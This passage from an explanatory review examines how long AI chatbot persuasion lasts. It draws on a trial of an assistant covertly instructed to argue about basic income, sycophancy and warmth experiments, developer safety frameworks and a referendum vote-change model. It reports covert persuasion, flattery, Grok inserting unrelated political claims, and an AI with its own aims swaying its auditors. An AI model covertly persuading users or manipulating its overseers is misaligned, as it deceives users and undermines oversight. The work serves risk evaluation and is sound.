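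The researchers then randomly assigned people to three groups. They paid everyone $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, on any subject.

| Group | People | Assistant during the eight weeks | Chat inside the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Argued against the person's view of basic income when it could | Impressions of autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Impressions of autumn |
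| Overt | 632 | Ordinary | Openly persuasive, about basic income |

In the stealth group, the assistant argued against each person's initial view of basic income. For neutral people, the researchers chose the assistant's side at random. The assistant had confidential instructions to mention the policy only briefly, and only when a conversation had already reached a related subject, such as jobs or taxes.

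Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it should have been an easy case. Few Americans have settled views on it, politicians from both parties have backed similar ideas, and it has some connection to everyday questions about work and money. An AI company might also want to promote it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a non-profit that has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

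### How often the arguments reached people

The stealth group had 92,308 conversations, and basic income came up in about 3.4% of them. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the group to encounter it at least once, but only a third had after five weeks.

The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. All three groups got these features, so the comparison stayed fair. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had come across basic income. The researchers estimate that reaching as many people without the changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

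Even these figures overstate how much persuasion took place, because the assistant sometimes mentioned the policy without arguing its assigned side. Before the final survey opened, only 44% of the group had a conversation in which the assistant clearly argued that side.

The assistant would have had fewer chances to discuss many other political subjects. On this platform, immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%, compared with 4.5% for everyday questions about money and work.

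### A small effect from stealth and a large one from a single chat

The stealth effect (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07 SD) amounts to about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It narrowly passed the researchers' preregistered test, which looked only for movement towards the assistant's side. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point (CI −1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points after the overt chat.

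In a separate online experiment with 1,000 people, the researchers tested the platform's two models in single chats where the models openly tried to persuade people about basic income. DeepSeek V3.2, the default model, moved attitudes by 0.56 SD, and Claude Sonnet 5 moved them by 0.82 SD, so weak models don't explain the gap.

Rare exposure explains part of the stealth assistant's smaller effect. But the estimated effect on people who heard the argument because of their group was only 0.07 SD, a fifth of the effect of the overt chat. The stealth assistant's arguments were also much shorter. When it raised basic income, the sentences naming the policy came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat.

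The tenfold difference probably reflects timing as well as weaker persuasion. The researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the chat, while many people in the stealth group had last heard an argument days or weeks before the final survey, so some of the effect could have faded.

### Was the effect larger soon after a conversation?

Velez and colleagues looked at people who had recently had an "opening", a conversation in which they wrote something that could have led the stealth assistant to mention basic income. They identified openings in all three groups, although only the stealth assistant had instructions to use them.

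| Opening before the final survey | People | Stealth effect in SD (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| On the same day | 289 | 0.122 (0.01 to 0.23) |
| Within 24 hours | 623 | 0.099 (0.03 to 0.17) |
| Within 7 days | 1,834 | 0.059 (0.02 to 0.10) |
| Everyone, with or without one | 2,566 | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) |

The rows overlap because anyone with an opening in the last day also had one in the last week. If we treat each larger group's effect as a weighted average of its parts, the effect was roughly 0.10 SD for people with an opening in the last day, 0.04 SD for people whose latest opening was one to seven days old, and slightly below zero for everyone else. We would expect this pattern if a brief argument moved people a little and most of the effect was gone within a week.

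However, these figures aren't causal estimates of fading. Random assignment made the full groups comparable, but the researchers formed these subgroups according to what people did after the persuasion had begun. People who ask a chatbot about money the day before a survey may use it more or care more about economics, and might have been easier to persuade regardless of timing.

The stealth assistant could also have influenced who ended up in each subgroup. Suppose its remarks annoyed some users, who then stopped asking it about money. The people in its group with recent openings would then be unusually receptive, while those in the other groups would still include the easily annoyed. The number of openings was almost the same with and without stealth persuasion, at about 18 per person, which makes a large distortion less likely. But the groups could still have differed in what kinds of people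 were having those conversations.

The researchers also came up with this analysis after seeing their data. A sounder test would stop the arguments at a randomly chosen time for each person and then survey everyone on the same day.

### Did the effect build up?

In seven surveys over eight weeks, the estimated effect on attitudes stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 SD, and the researchers could never distinguish it from zero.

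These surveys rule out strong growth, but not slow growth. The final survey included only one of the three questions. Each estimate had a margin of error of nearly 0.04 SD, so an effect that climbed steadily from zero to 0.034 SD would have produced much the same results. Many people also heard their first argument only in the last three weeks.

The researchers then tested whether people with more opportunities for persuasion changed their views more. They reran the beginnings of each person's conversations from the first four weeks, before the arguments started, with the stealth instructions to see how often the assistant would have brought up basic income. These conversations are a better way to divide people than their recent ones because the persuasion couldn't have influenced them.

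The third of people with the most predicted openings did have more persuasive conversations, averaging 1.87 compared with 0.78 in the lowest third. But the effect was no larger among people with more predicted openings.

Extra exposure may have had an effect that the trial was too small to detect. The top third had only about one more short conversation than the bottom third. If every persuasive conversation had the same effect, each would have shifted attitudes by just under 0.03 SD, and the top third would have moved about 0.03 SD further.

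Participants had an average of about 1.2 persuasive conversations each in eight weeks, so very little attitude change could have accumulated. The trial is a realistic test of a cautious attempt to influence users through their everyday questions. To learn whether shifts build up, researchers would need to study people who had heard the argument ten or twenty times.

With the follow-up cancelled, the trial also can't show whether either effect lasted.

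### The pilot on social media

The team's pilot comes closer to measuring durability. In it, the assistant gave some participants a favourable account of social media and others a balanced one. The effect fell from 0.168 SD to 0.101 SD in three weeks and was no longer detectable after about nine weeks.

The pilot's initial effect was about five times as large as the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion on the same platform, with many of the same people. In the pilot, the researchers made sure the subject came up, and the assistant could argue for longer once it did.

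The effect differed between questions. People who had heard the favourable case were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, by 0.19 SD at first and by about 0.11 SD eight weeks later. Their own judgement of whether social media does more good than harm moved by only 0.07 SD, and the researchers couldn't detect that change in any later survey. People may have kept a new belief about what scientists think without changing their overall opinion to match. This interpretation is tentative because the pilot wasn't preregistered and a pattern across five questions could easily be partly due to chance.

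### Four weekly conversations in Italy

The Italian participants discussed the same subject far more often than the American voters did. Carrillo and colleagues had 770 people talk to a chatbot once a week for four weeks, with each side sending ten messages per session. Each person discussed either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths in all four sessions. The first message had to state the person's own position in at least 50 words, and the platform then offered ready-made replies to challenge the chatbot's messages.

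After each conversation, participants rated the strength of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views. People who began highly convinced rarely became much less convinced. Their ratings of how much their views had changed varied more, and many reported a fair amount of change. Carrillo and colleagues interpret this as a difference between feeling influenced and giving up a position.

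That is plausible, but the study is poor evidence that four weeks of conversation do not change attitudes. It had no untreated group, so we cannot tell whether convictions stayed level because the chatbots had no effect or because they offset a drift in the other direction.

The first rating also came after the first conversation. If that conversation shifted someone by ten points and the next three kept her there, her ratings would show no change.

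Smaller shifts would be hard to see in any case. The researchers sorted the ratings into five bands, some of them 30 points wide, and counted how often people moved between them. A shift of five points would leave most people in the same band. They also compared the results with a version of the data with the later answers randomly shuffled. Real opinions are nearly always more consistent than shuffled ones, so this comparison would be unlikely to reveal a small shift.

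### Feelings about the chatbot

Repeated use could also make a chatbot more persuasive by building trust or attachment, even if nobody hears the same argument twice.

*Tailored to you* followed 992 people who spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days asking a chatbot for relationship advice. The chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a questionnaire for another, and no personal information for a third. People in all three groups became closer to the chatbot and more inclined to take its advice.

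People grew closer to the chatbot at about the same rate whether or not it could remember the previous day. After the first session, people whose chatbot had memory and instructions to personalise were less inclined to follow its advice than people with an ordinary one. The chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so the difference may have come from the instructions. At the end of the five days, the memory group accepted slightly more of the AI's plausible suggestions in a creative task, but no more of its impossible ones.

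Over several weeks, people's feelings can change in different directions at once. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal calculations to make it warmer and more personal for some people and colder and more formal for others.

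At first, people rated the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 0 to 100 scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Over the same month, people became sadder about each week's conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. People also felt less understood over time.

Kirk and colleagues compared these results with a separate study in which 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. After four weeks of chats, people who had talked to a warm version of the chatbot were 5.8 points more interested in AI companionship than people who had talked to a cold one, and their belief that AI is conscious was 4.9 points stronger. About a month after a single session, the differences were 1.3 and 0.9 points, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

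Whether AI is conscious is a question about the world, so in this case repeated conversations changed more than people's feelings about their own chatbot. But it is unclear whether repetition was necessary. People in the four-week study answered at the end of their last session, while those who had only one session answered a month later. One session may have had no effect, or an effect that faded. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to the studies, although they did randomise the chatbot's warmth within each.

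### Turning to AI with personal problems

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, in a trial they ran with OpenAI. Among the 981 people they analysed, the share who would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. The share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both).

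Every group used the chatbot, so the overall rise could partly reflect a general trend. But the researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of conversation, and the change depended on which kind they had.

| Type of conversation | Would choose AI before | Would choose AI after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 points |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 points |
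| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 points |

People became more willing to confide in an AI when they had talked with a chatbot about their own lives or about whatever they liked. Daily use alone doesn't seem to have been enough to cause this change.

The starting percentages are a reason for caution, though. Random assignment should have made them similar, and an 11-point gap between the personal and non-personal groups would rarely arise by chance with samples of this size. Shi and colleagues excluded more than half of the people who had enrolled, mostly for not completing enough of the study. People who disliked confiding in an AI may have been more likely to leave the personal group. The researchers adjusted for the starting preferences, but that wouldn't remove every difference between the people who stayed in each group.

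Preferences can also shift after a single conversation. In two of their other experiments, people talked about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. They answered straight after the conversation, so it isn't clear how long this preference lasted.

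### Three weeks of flattery

A chatbot could also affect attitudes through sycophancy, by telling people every day that they are right. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. The researchers chose dilemmas in which people might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep, so that agreement could do harm.

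People normally prefer to take such problems to friends and family. That preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among people who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted throughout the three weeks. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with others as the neutral group did.

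Over three weeks, people's certainty after each conversation stayed flat or fell slightly, and it didn't differ detectably between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The sycophantic chatbot also had no detectable effect on intellectual humility. People increasingly felt that the chatbot understood them, even though it couldn't remember their earlier conversations.

This is evidence against the idea that flattery steadily hardens people's views, but only for personal dilemmas. Participants chose from 16 topics each time, so the chatbot may rarely have praised the same opinion twice. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people's political views more extreme. To find out whether that effect grows, researchers would need to have people discuss the same political issue in several conversations.

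*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) examined how people's use of AI changed in a three-week trial with sycophantic, balanced and challenging chatbots. People increasingly treated the sycophantic chatbot as an "oracle", for example by asking it to interpret them and their relationships. This kind of use also trended upwards in the other two groups, though the increase was statistically significant only in the sycophantic group. A direct comparison found no difference between the three groups (p = 0.99), so the trial doesn't show that flattery caused the increase.

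### Does a familiar chatbot persuade better?

Trends in how close people felt to a chatbot differed between trials. Closeness rose over five days in *Tailored to you* but fell over four weeks in the study by Kirk and colleagues. In the sycophancy trial, feeling understood rose over three weeks. The trials used different models and questions, so any of these trends might be specific to one chatbot.

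Even where trust grows, its effect on persuasion is uncertain. In the Italian study, people who trusted AI more reported larger changes in opinion. They may have been easier to persuade, or just more willing to credit a chatbot with influencing them. In the basic income trial, the stealth effect was 0.060 SD among people who had trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 SD among people who hadn't. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

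The results of the overt chat in that trial also don't suggest that familiarity makes a chatbot much more persuasive. The chat moved people who had used the platform for about twelve weeks by 0.36 SD, less than either model moved strangers in the separate online experiment. The comparison is rough because the participants came from different places and the overt chat took place inside a survey, where people may not have thought of it as their usual assistant.

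Persuasion might also reduce the goodwill that familiarity creates. Compared with the control group, people in the stealth group rated the assistant 0.13 SD higher on trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD higher on bias. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. Still, they sent about as many messages as the other groups during the trial, and their trust in the platform didn't detectably fall.

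A direct test would have the same assistant argue for the same policy with some people on their first day and with others after a month of use. Kirk and colleagues collected data that could come close to such a test. In their four-week study, about half of the people discussed British policy debates with a chatbot that argued in favour of the policy, and rated their support for it before and after each conversation. Those ratings could show whether the twentieth conversation changed people's support more than the first, but the researchers plan to report their persuasion results in a separate paper.

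## What does a one-off persuasion test say about risk?

A test that records people's opinions right after one chat estimates how much a persuasive conversation shifts those opinions. To estimate a risk, we also need to know how many people the model reaches, how likely each person is to have such a conversation, and how much of the effect remains when they act. In their published safety frameworks, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind commits to measuring how long the effect lasts.

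### How developers rate persuasion

In a safety framework, an AI company sets out which dangers it tests its models for and which results would make it delay a release or add protections.

OpenAI originally rated each model's persuasion risk on a scale from low to critical. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that OpenAI gave its o1 model a "medium" rating mainly because people who read its messages thought they were persuasive. Such judgments are weaker evidence than a one-off test of attitudes, because people are bad at guessing which messages change minds.

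In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in this way. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel the harm at once or that there is no feasible way to put it right. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria, but doesn't specify which ones it fails. It also says that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It still bans the use of its products to manipulate political views and investigates influence operations.

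Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be moving persuasion out of its core risks, perhaps to treat it as a matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the company's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He thinks OpenAI is treating persuasion as an ordinary, reversible harm, and he doesn't expect persuasion to remain one.

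OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, again includes harmful manipulation among its risk categories. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories (cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, and loss of control over AI), but not yet for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring can catch an influence operation, but finding out whether users' opinions have changed also requires asking them.

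The EU's requirements come from a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Harmful manipulation is also one of four risk categories in *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote for an imaginary developer. OpenAI wrote its own framework partly to comply with the code. Its plans for assessing manipulation include no follow-up surveys, so OpenAI evidently doesn't think the code requires them.

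Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for manipulation, which the company calls exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, so that we could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. The change has to occur "over the course of interactions with the model". That could cover weeks of use, but Google DeepMind doesn't say how many interactions it means or when to measure the change.

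Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 people. In it, 421 talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and given manipulative techniques it could use, while 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. Everyone rated their opinion before and immediately afterwards, and could then donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition. The report describes no later survey. Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not detectably more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google DeepMind concluded that the model hadn't reached the threshold.

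*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger version of this test, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The conversations lasted at least five turns and covered public policy, finance or health. The effects differed between topics and between countries, so even a model's immediate effect can't be given as a single number. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a summary of the work for Google DeepMind, lists more sensitive topics, audio, video and AI agents among the things to study next, but doesn't mention how long the effects last.

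A one-off test can show whether a new model is more persuasive than the previous one if their effects fade at about the same rate. That assumption is plausible but unproven, since the main follow-up studies don't report retention separately for different models. The test is much less useful for judging whether a model could cause severe harm, because that also depends on how many people the model reaches. A model that shifts millions of people by two points is more dangerous than one that shifts very few people by ten.

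### From one conversation to a vote

Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A voter has to receive a message before she can accept it. Most chatbot experiments skip the first step by paying people to have the conversation, so they measure only acceptance.

For a vote, we also have to allow for fading:

votes changed = people reached × chance of a persuasive conversation × immediate effect × share left on the day

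Suppose that a million people use an assistant and will all vote in a referendum on building more nuclear power stations. Without the assistant, 495,000 would vote yes and 505,000 would vote no. The owner of the assistant instructs it to argue for yes. The example then needs these assumptions:

- One person in ten has a persuasive conversation about the referendum. This is a guess. In the eight-week trial on basic income, 44% of people heard the assistant clearly argue its side, but the researchers had chosen an easy subject and paid people to keep using the platform.
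- The conversation immediately raises support for yes by 10 percentage points. Measured effects range from about 2 points for a presidential candidate to 21 points for a basic income of $1,500 a month.
- The share of the effect left is 90% after one day, 40% after one month and 14% after ten months. The figures for one month and ten months come from the British follow-ups on policy views. Nobody has measured the figure for one day. The three decay curves described earlier put it at 92% to 97%, but it would be close to 50% if half of the immediate effect were politeness.
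- Nobody has more than one such conversation, and all the conversations take place on the same day. People vote as they would have answered a survey and don't influence their friends. Nobody runs a chatbot for the no side.

If the vote takes place right after the conversations, the assistant changes 1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 10,000 votes. The table shows how many it changes if the vote takes place later.

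| Time until the vote | Share left | Votes changed | Yes votes | No votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 90% | 9,000 | 504,000 | 496,000 |
| One month | 40% | 4,000 | 499,000 | 501,000 |
| Ten months | 14% | 1,400 | 496,400 | 503,600 |

The assistant changes the result only if the conversations take place shortly before the vote. In all three cases, a one-off test would have found the same 10-point effect.

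The result after one month depends heavily on how much of the effect lasts, and another experiment suggests that more of it does. Chen and colleagues had an AI chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local students. Support for immigrants rose by 0.363 points more on a five-point scale among people who talked to the chatbot than among people who watched an unrelated video. Five weeks later the difference was 0.206 points, so 57% of the effect remained. The confidence interval at follow-up corresponds to retention of 39% to 74%, and the British figures of 36% to 42% are around the bottom of that range. With 57% retention in the referendum example, 5,700 votes would still be changed after a month, and yes would win by 500,700 to 499,300.

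This is less certain because only 66% of the participants answered the second survey. If everyone else had lost the whole effect, overall retention would be about 37%.

The number of votes changed depends more on how many users have a persuasive conversation than on how much of the effect lasts. The assistant would change 900 votes by the next day if 1% of users had one, and 39,600 if 44% did, a 44-fold difference. Waiting ten months instead of one day changes the number about sixfold.

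A campaign can spend money to raise the chance of a conversation. Chen and colleagues estimate that, including the cost of getting people's attention, persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. Each vote costs more if the effect fades before election day. If half of the effect has gone by then, the campaign has to persuade twice as many people to get the same number of votes.

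Fading doesn't necessarily make chatbots less cost-effective than other ways of persuading people, though. In the immigration experiment, another group watched a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why he supported the policy. The video's effect fell from 0.349 to 0.196 points, so 56% of it remained, almost exactly the same share as for the chatbot. If both methods lose the same proportion, whichever costs less per point of initial attitude change also costs less per point of lasting change. The share that lasts therefore greatly affects how many votes are at stake, but it may have little bearing on whether AI makes campaigns more powerful than they already were.

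### How long does the effect have to last?

Whether fading protects people depends on how soon they act.

| Harm | How long the effect has to last |
|---|---|
| Sending money to a scammer, or making a donation or purchase under pressure | Minutes |
| Approving an unsafe AI system after talking to it | Until the reviewer signs off |
| Casting a vote | Until the person votes |
| Joining an extremist group or cult | Until other members take over the persuasion |
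| A lasting change in what the public believes | Months or years, unless someone keeps renewing it |

Measuring persuasion minutes after the chat is about the right timing for assessing scams. In the charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people had already given their money by the time the effect faded. Akbulut's team also gave people choices involving real money, which are a better guide to this harm than changes in their ratings. Neither experiment shows how often someone would willingly talk to a scammer's chatbot, though a scammer needs only a few successes.

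Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that an AI system with aims of its own could persuade the people responsible for auditing it. The referendum formula is of little use here because it multiplies an average effect by a large number of people, whereas in an audit a handful of people make one decision. A model that moves the average person by only a few points could still be dangerous if it occasionally persuades one reviewer completely. An auditor might wait a day before deciding or ask a colleague who hasn't talked to the model, and either would make a brief effect less dangerous.

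Elections fall in between. Voting often lasts several weeks because many people vote early or by post. A campaign could talk to each person just before she fills in her ballot, so the threat may be closer to a conversation the evening before she votes than to one ten months before the election.

The risk to public belief depends mainly on how long the shifts last. A government that wanted its citizens to believe something false for years couldn't rely on one conversation with each of them if most of the effect faded. It would have to repeat the conversations, or control enough of what else people read to keep them from returning to their earlier views.

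A brief change of opinion can also have lasting results. Voters may return to their old opinions within months, but the government they elected stays in office for years and the power stations they approved stay for decades. So persuasion can do harm even if opinions recover. OpenAI's criterion is that the *harm* must be instantaneous or irremediable, and a harm can be hard to reverse even when the change of opinion that caused it fades.

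### Why one-off tests might overstate the risk

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that paying someone to argue with a chatbot removes the hardest part of persuasion. He accepts that models can change people's minds, but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting somebody's attention is difficult, and moving a person who already has a view is harder still. He expects these difficulties to limit both the harm and the good that persuasive AI can do for the foreseeable future.

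Velez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their trial, in which eight weeks of hidden persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of one open argument. They argue that an AI company would have to persuade people openly to have much influence, which regulators and customers would notice more easily. For example, in May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed because the claims had nothing to do with what they had asked.

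The average shift across all users is very small because few of them have the conversation and most of its effect fades. If one person in ten hears the argument and 14% of the effect remains ten months later, a 10-point shift in a test becomes an average of 0.14 points, which a survey of thousands of people wouldn't detect.

Judging a chatbot's risk also requires comparing it with existing methods of persuasion. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds, on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The ads did slightly better than the chatbot, by 0.059 points on the five-point scale. If a short video persuades people as well as a chatbot does, a test showing that the chatbot changes minds doesn't show that it adds a new danger.

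That last argument is weaker now. In the second experiment, the chatbot (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) typically wrote 281 words over the whole conversation. The AI persuaders in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues averaged 294 words per reply, and they lost their advantage over coached debaters when the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as a person. Among people who began opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI without these limits, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. The cost estimate of $48 to $74 is therefore probably too high now, provided that voters are willing to read that much.

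The argument about attention is stronger, but it applies best to an assistant that has to wait for the right subject to come up. A campaign can start the conversation itself. Hackenburg and colleagues note that American campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and that some campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations. Most people will ignore such a message, as they ignore most campaign texts, but the campaign doesn't need a high response rate if each extra conversation costs almost nothing.

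Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and some of them bring up politics themselves. Someone who asks an assistant how to vote is already giving it the attention that Simon considers hard to get. These people may be a small share of users, but they may also be more undecided than average.

### Why they might understate it

A persuader can time conversations so that less of their effect fades before a vote. If people had their conversations at random times in the ten months before the vote, an average of 11% to 24% of the effect would be left on polling day under the three decay curves. If everyone had the conversation the day before, 92% to 97% would be left, or roughly four to nine times as much. The ten-month follow-up is therefore reassuring about elections only if persuaders don't concentrate their conversations close to the vote.

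People also use the same assistant repeatedly, and Velez and colleagues accept that experiments with a single conversation and an unfamiliar chatbot could therefore understate the risk. If a persuader can renew an effect every week, it hardly matters that most of it would disappear in ten months. But the evidence that familiarity makes a chatbot more persuasive is weak, and no trial has yet shown political shifts building up over many conversations. Repeated use is a good reason to run longer tests, but it doesn't justify multiplying a one-off test's result by the number of conversations.

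The choice of comparison can hide part of a chatbot's effect. In the tests by Akbulut and colleagues, people who didn't talk to a chatbot instead read cards that also favoured one side. The tests therefore measure how much further the chatbot moves people than one-sided written arguments do. If the cards move people by 4 points and the chatbot by 10, the measured effect is 6 points. That number is right for judging whether AI is worse than a leaflet, but too low for estimating how far users' opinions would move if the assistant started to argue with them.

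The model a company tests may also be less persuasive than one deliberately trained to persuade. Simon points out that this kind of extra training mattered more than model size in the large British study of 2025. Fortune reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the company's 2025 framework for no longer requiring safety tests of models after such training. OpenAI treats the result of any single test of what a model can do as a lower bound, because users may later discover better techniques. That reasoning seems to apply to persuasion as well as to hacking.

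Small effects can matter when they all go in the same direction. Human canvassers differ in skill and work for different sides, but one widely used assistant could push users the same way in millions of conversations. Akbulut and colleagues argue more generally that harms too small to matter much to one person may add up to a large harm to society. In the referendum example, only one in ten users discusses the vote with the assistant, but the result still changes if those conversations happen the day before.

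The two arguments mostly concern different threats. A one-off test with paid participants probably greatly exaggerates the influence of an assistant that slips opinions into everyday chats, because the tested conversation seldom happens in ordinary use and the arguments are shorter when it does. The test is a reasonable guide to what a scammer can do once the victim is talking, since the harm is done before the effect fades. A campaign in the last days before a close election is more like the scammer than the assistant, but its main obstacle is getting voters to reply, which a test that pays people to reply can't measure.

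### What a better evaluation would report

The most useful addition to a one-off test would be the effect that remains after a week and after a month, in points and with a confidence interval. The percentage that remains isn't enough on its own, because 40% of a 2-point effect (0.8 points) is a much smaller problem than 20% of a 15-point effect (3 points). Evaluators should also report how many people in each group returned for the follow-ups.

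Google DeepMind couldn't measure how much of the effect lasts by sending another survey to its 610 participants. If people's ratings typically change by around 20 points for many reasons, a comparison of 421 people with 189 has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. An effect that shrank from 10 points to 4 would be barely detectable, and one that shrank to 1.4 would be too small to detect. To measure 1.4 points with a margin of error of 0.7, the company would need more than 12,000 people, even with two groups of equal size and no drop-out.

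Testing every model on that scale would be expensive and slow. Companies now release new models so often that a ten-month follow-up might finish after the model had been replaced. OpenAI gives frequent releases as a reason for preferring quick tests. As a sensible compromise, a company could measure the immediate effect of every model and run one large follow-up each year. It could then apply the retention figure from the follow-up to its newer models and disclose this.

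Debriefing is a more awkward problem. Participants in the tests by Akbulut and colleagues had to watch an explanatory video and pass a quiz about it before they left. People whom a chatbot has just tried to manipulate should be debriefed this way, but a survey a month later would then measure only the effect that remained after the correction. Delaying the debriefing might be acceptable for a conversation about nuclear power that used only true claims, but it would be much harder to justify for one that used fear to influence somebody's health decisions. Evaluators may therefore have to measure how long the effects of honest persuasion last and assume that those of manipulation fade at a similar rate, which could easily be wrong.

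Evaluators should also randomly vary the number of conversations to find out whether effects build up. They should include one group that talks about something neutral, to measure the total effect, and another that reads the arguments, to measure what the chatbot adds.

Counting manipulative remarks can't replace these measurements, though it is cheaper than surveying people. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but wasn't detectably better at changing minds. In the larger study, Akbulut and colleagues also found that how often a model used such techniques didn't consistently predict its success. The counts are still worth reporting because they help show how often a model tries to manipulate people without being told to.

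Finally, an evaluator should name a specific harm and combine all the numbers to estimate it. For the referendum, the central estimate was 4,000 votes one month after the conversations. But if the chance of a conversation could be anything from 1% to 44%, the immediate effect from 2 to 21 points, and the share of that effect remaining after a month from 36% to 74%, the estimate could be anywhere from about 70 votes to about 68,000. Most of that range comes from not knowing how often people have the conversation, which AI companies could estimate from their own usage records without another persuasion experiment.
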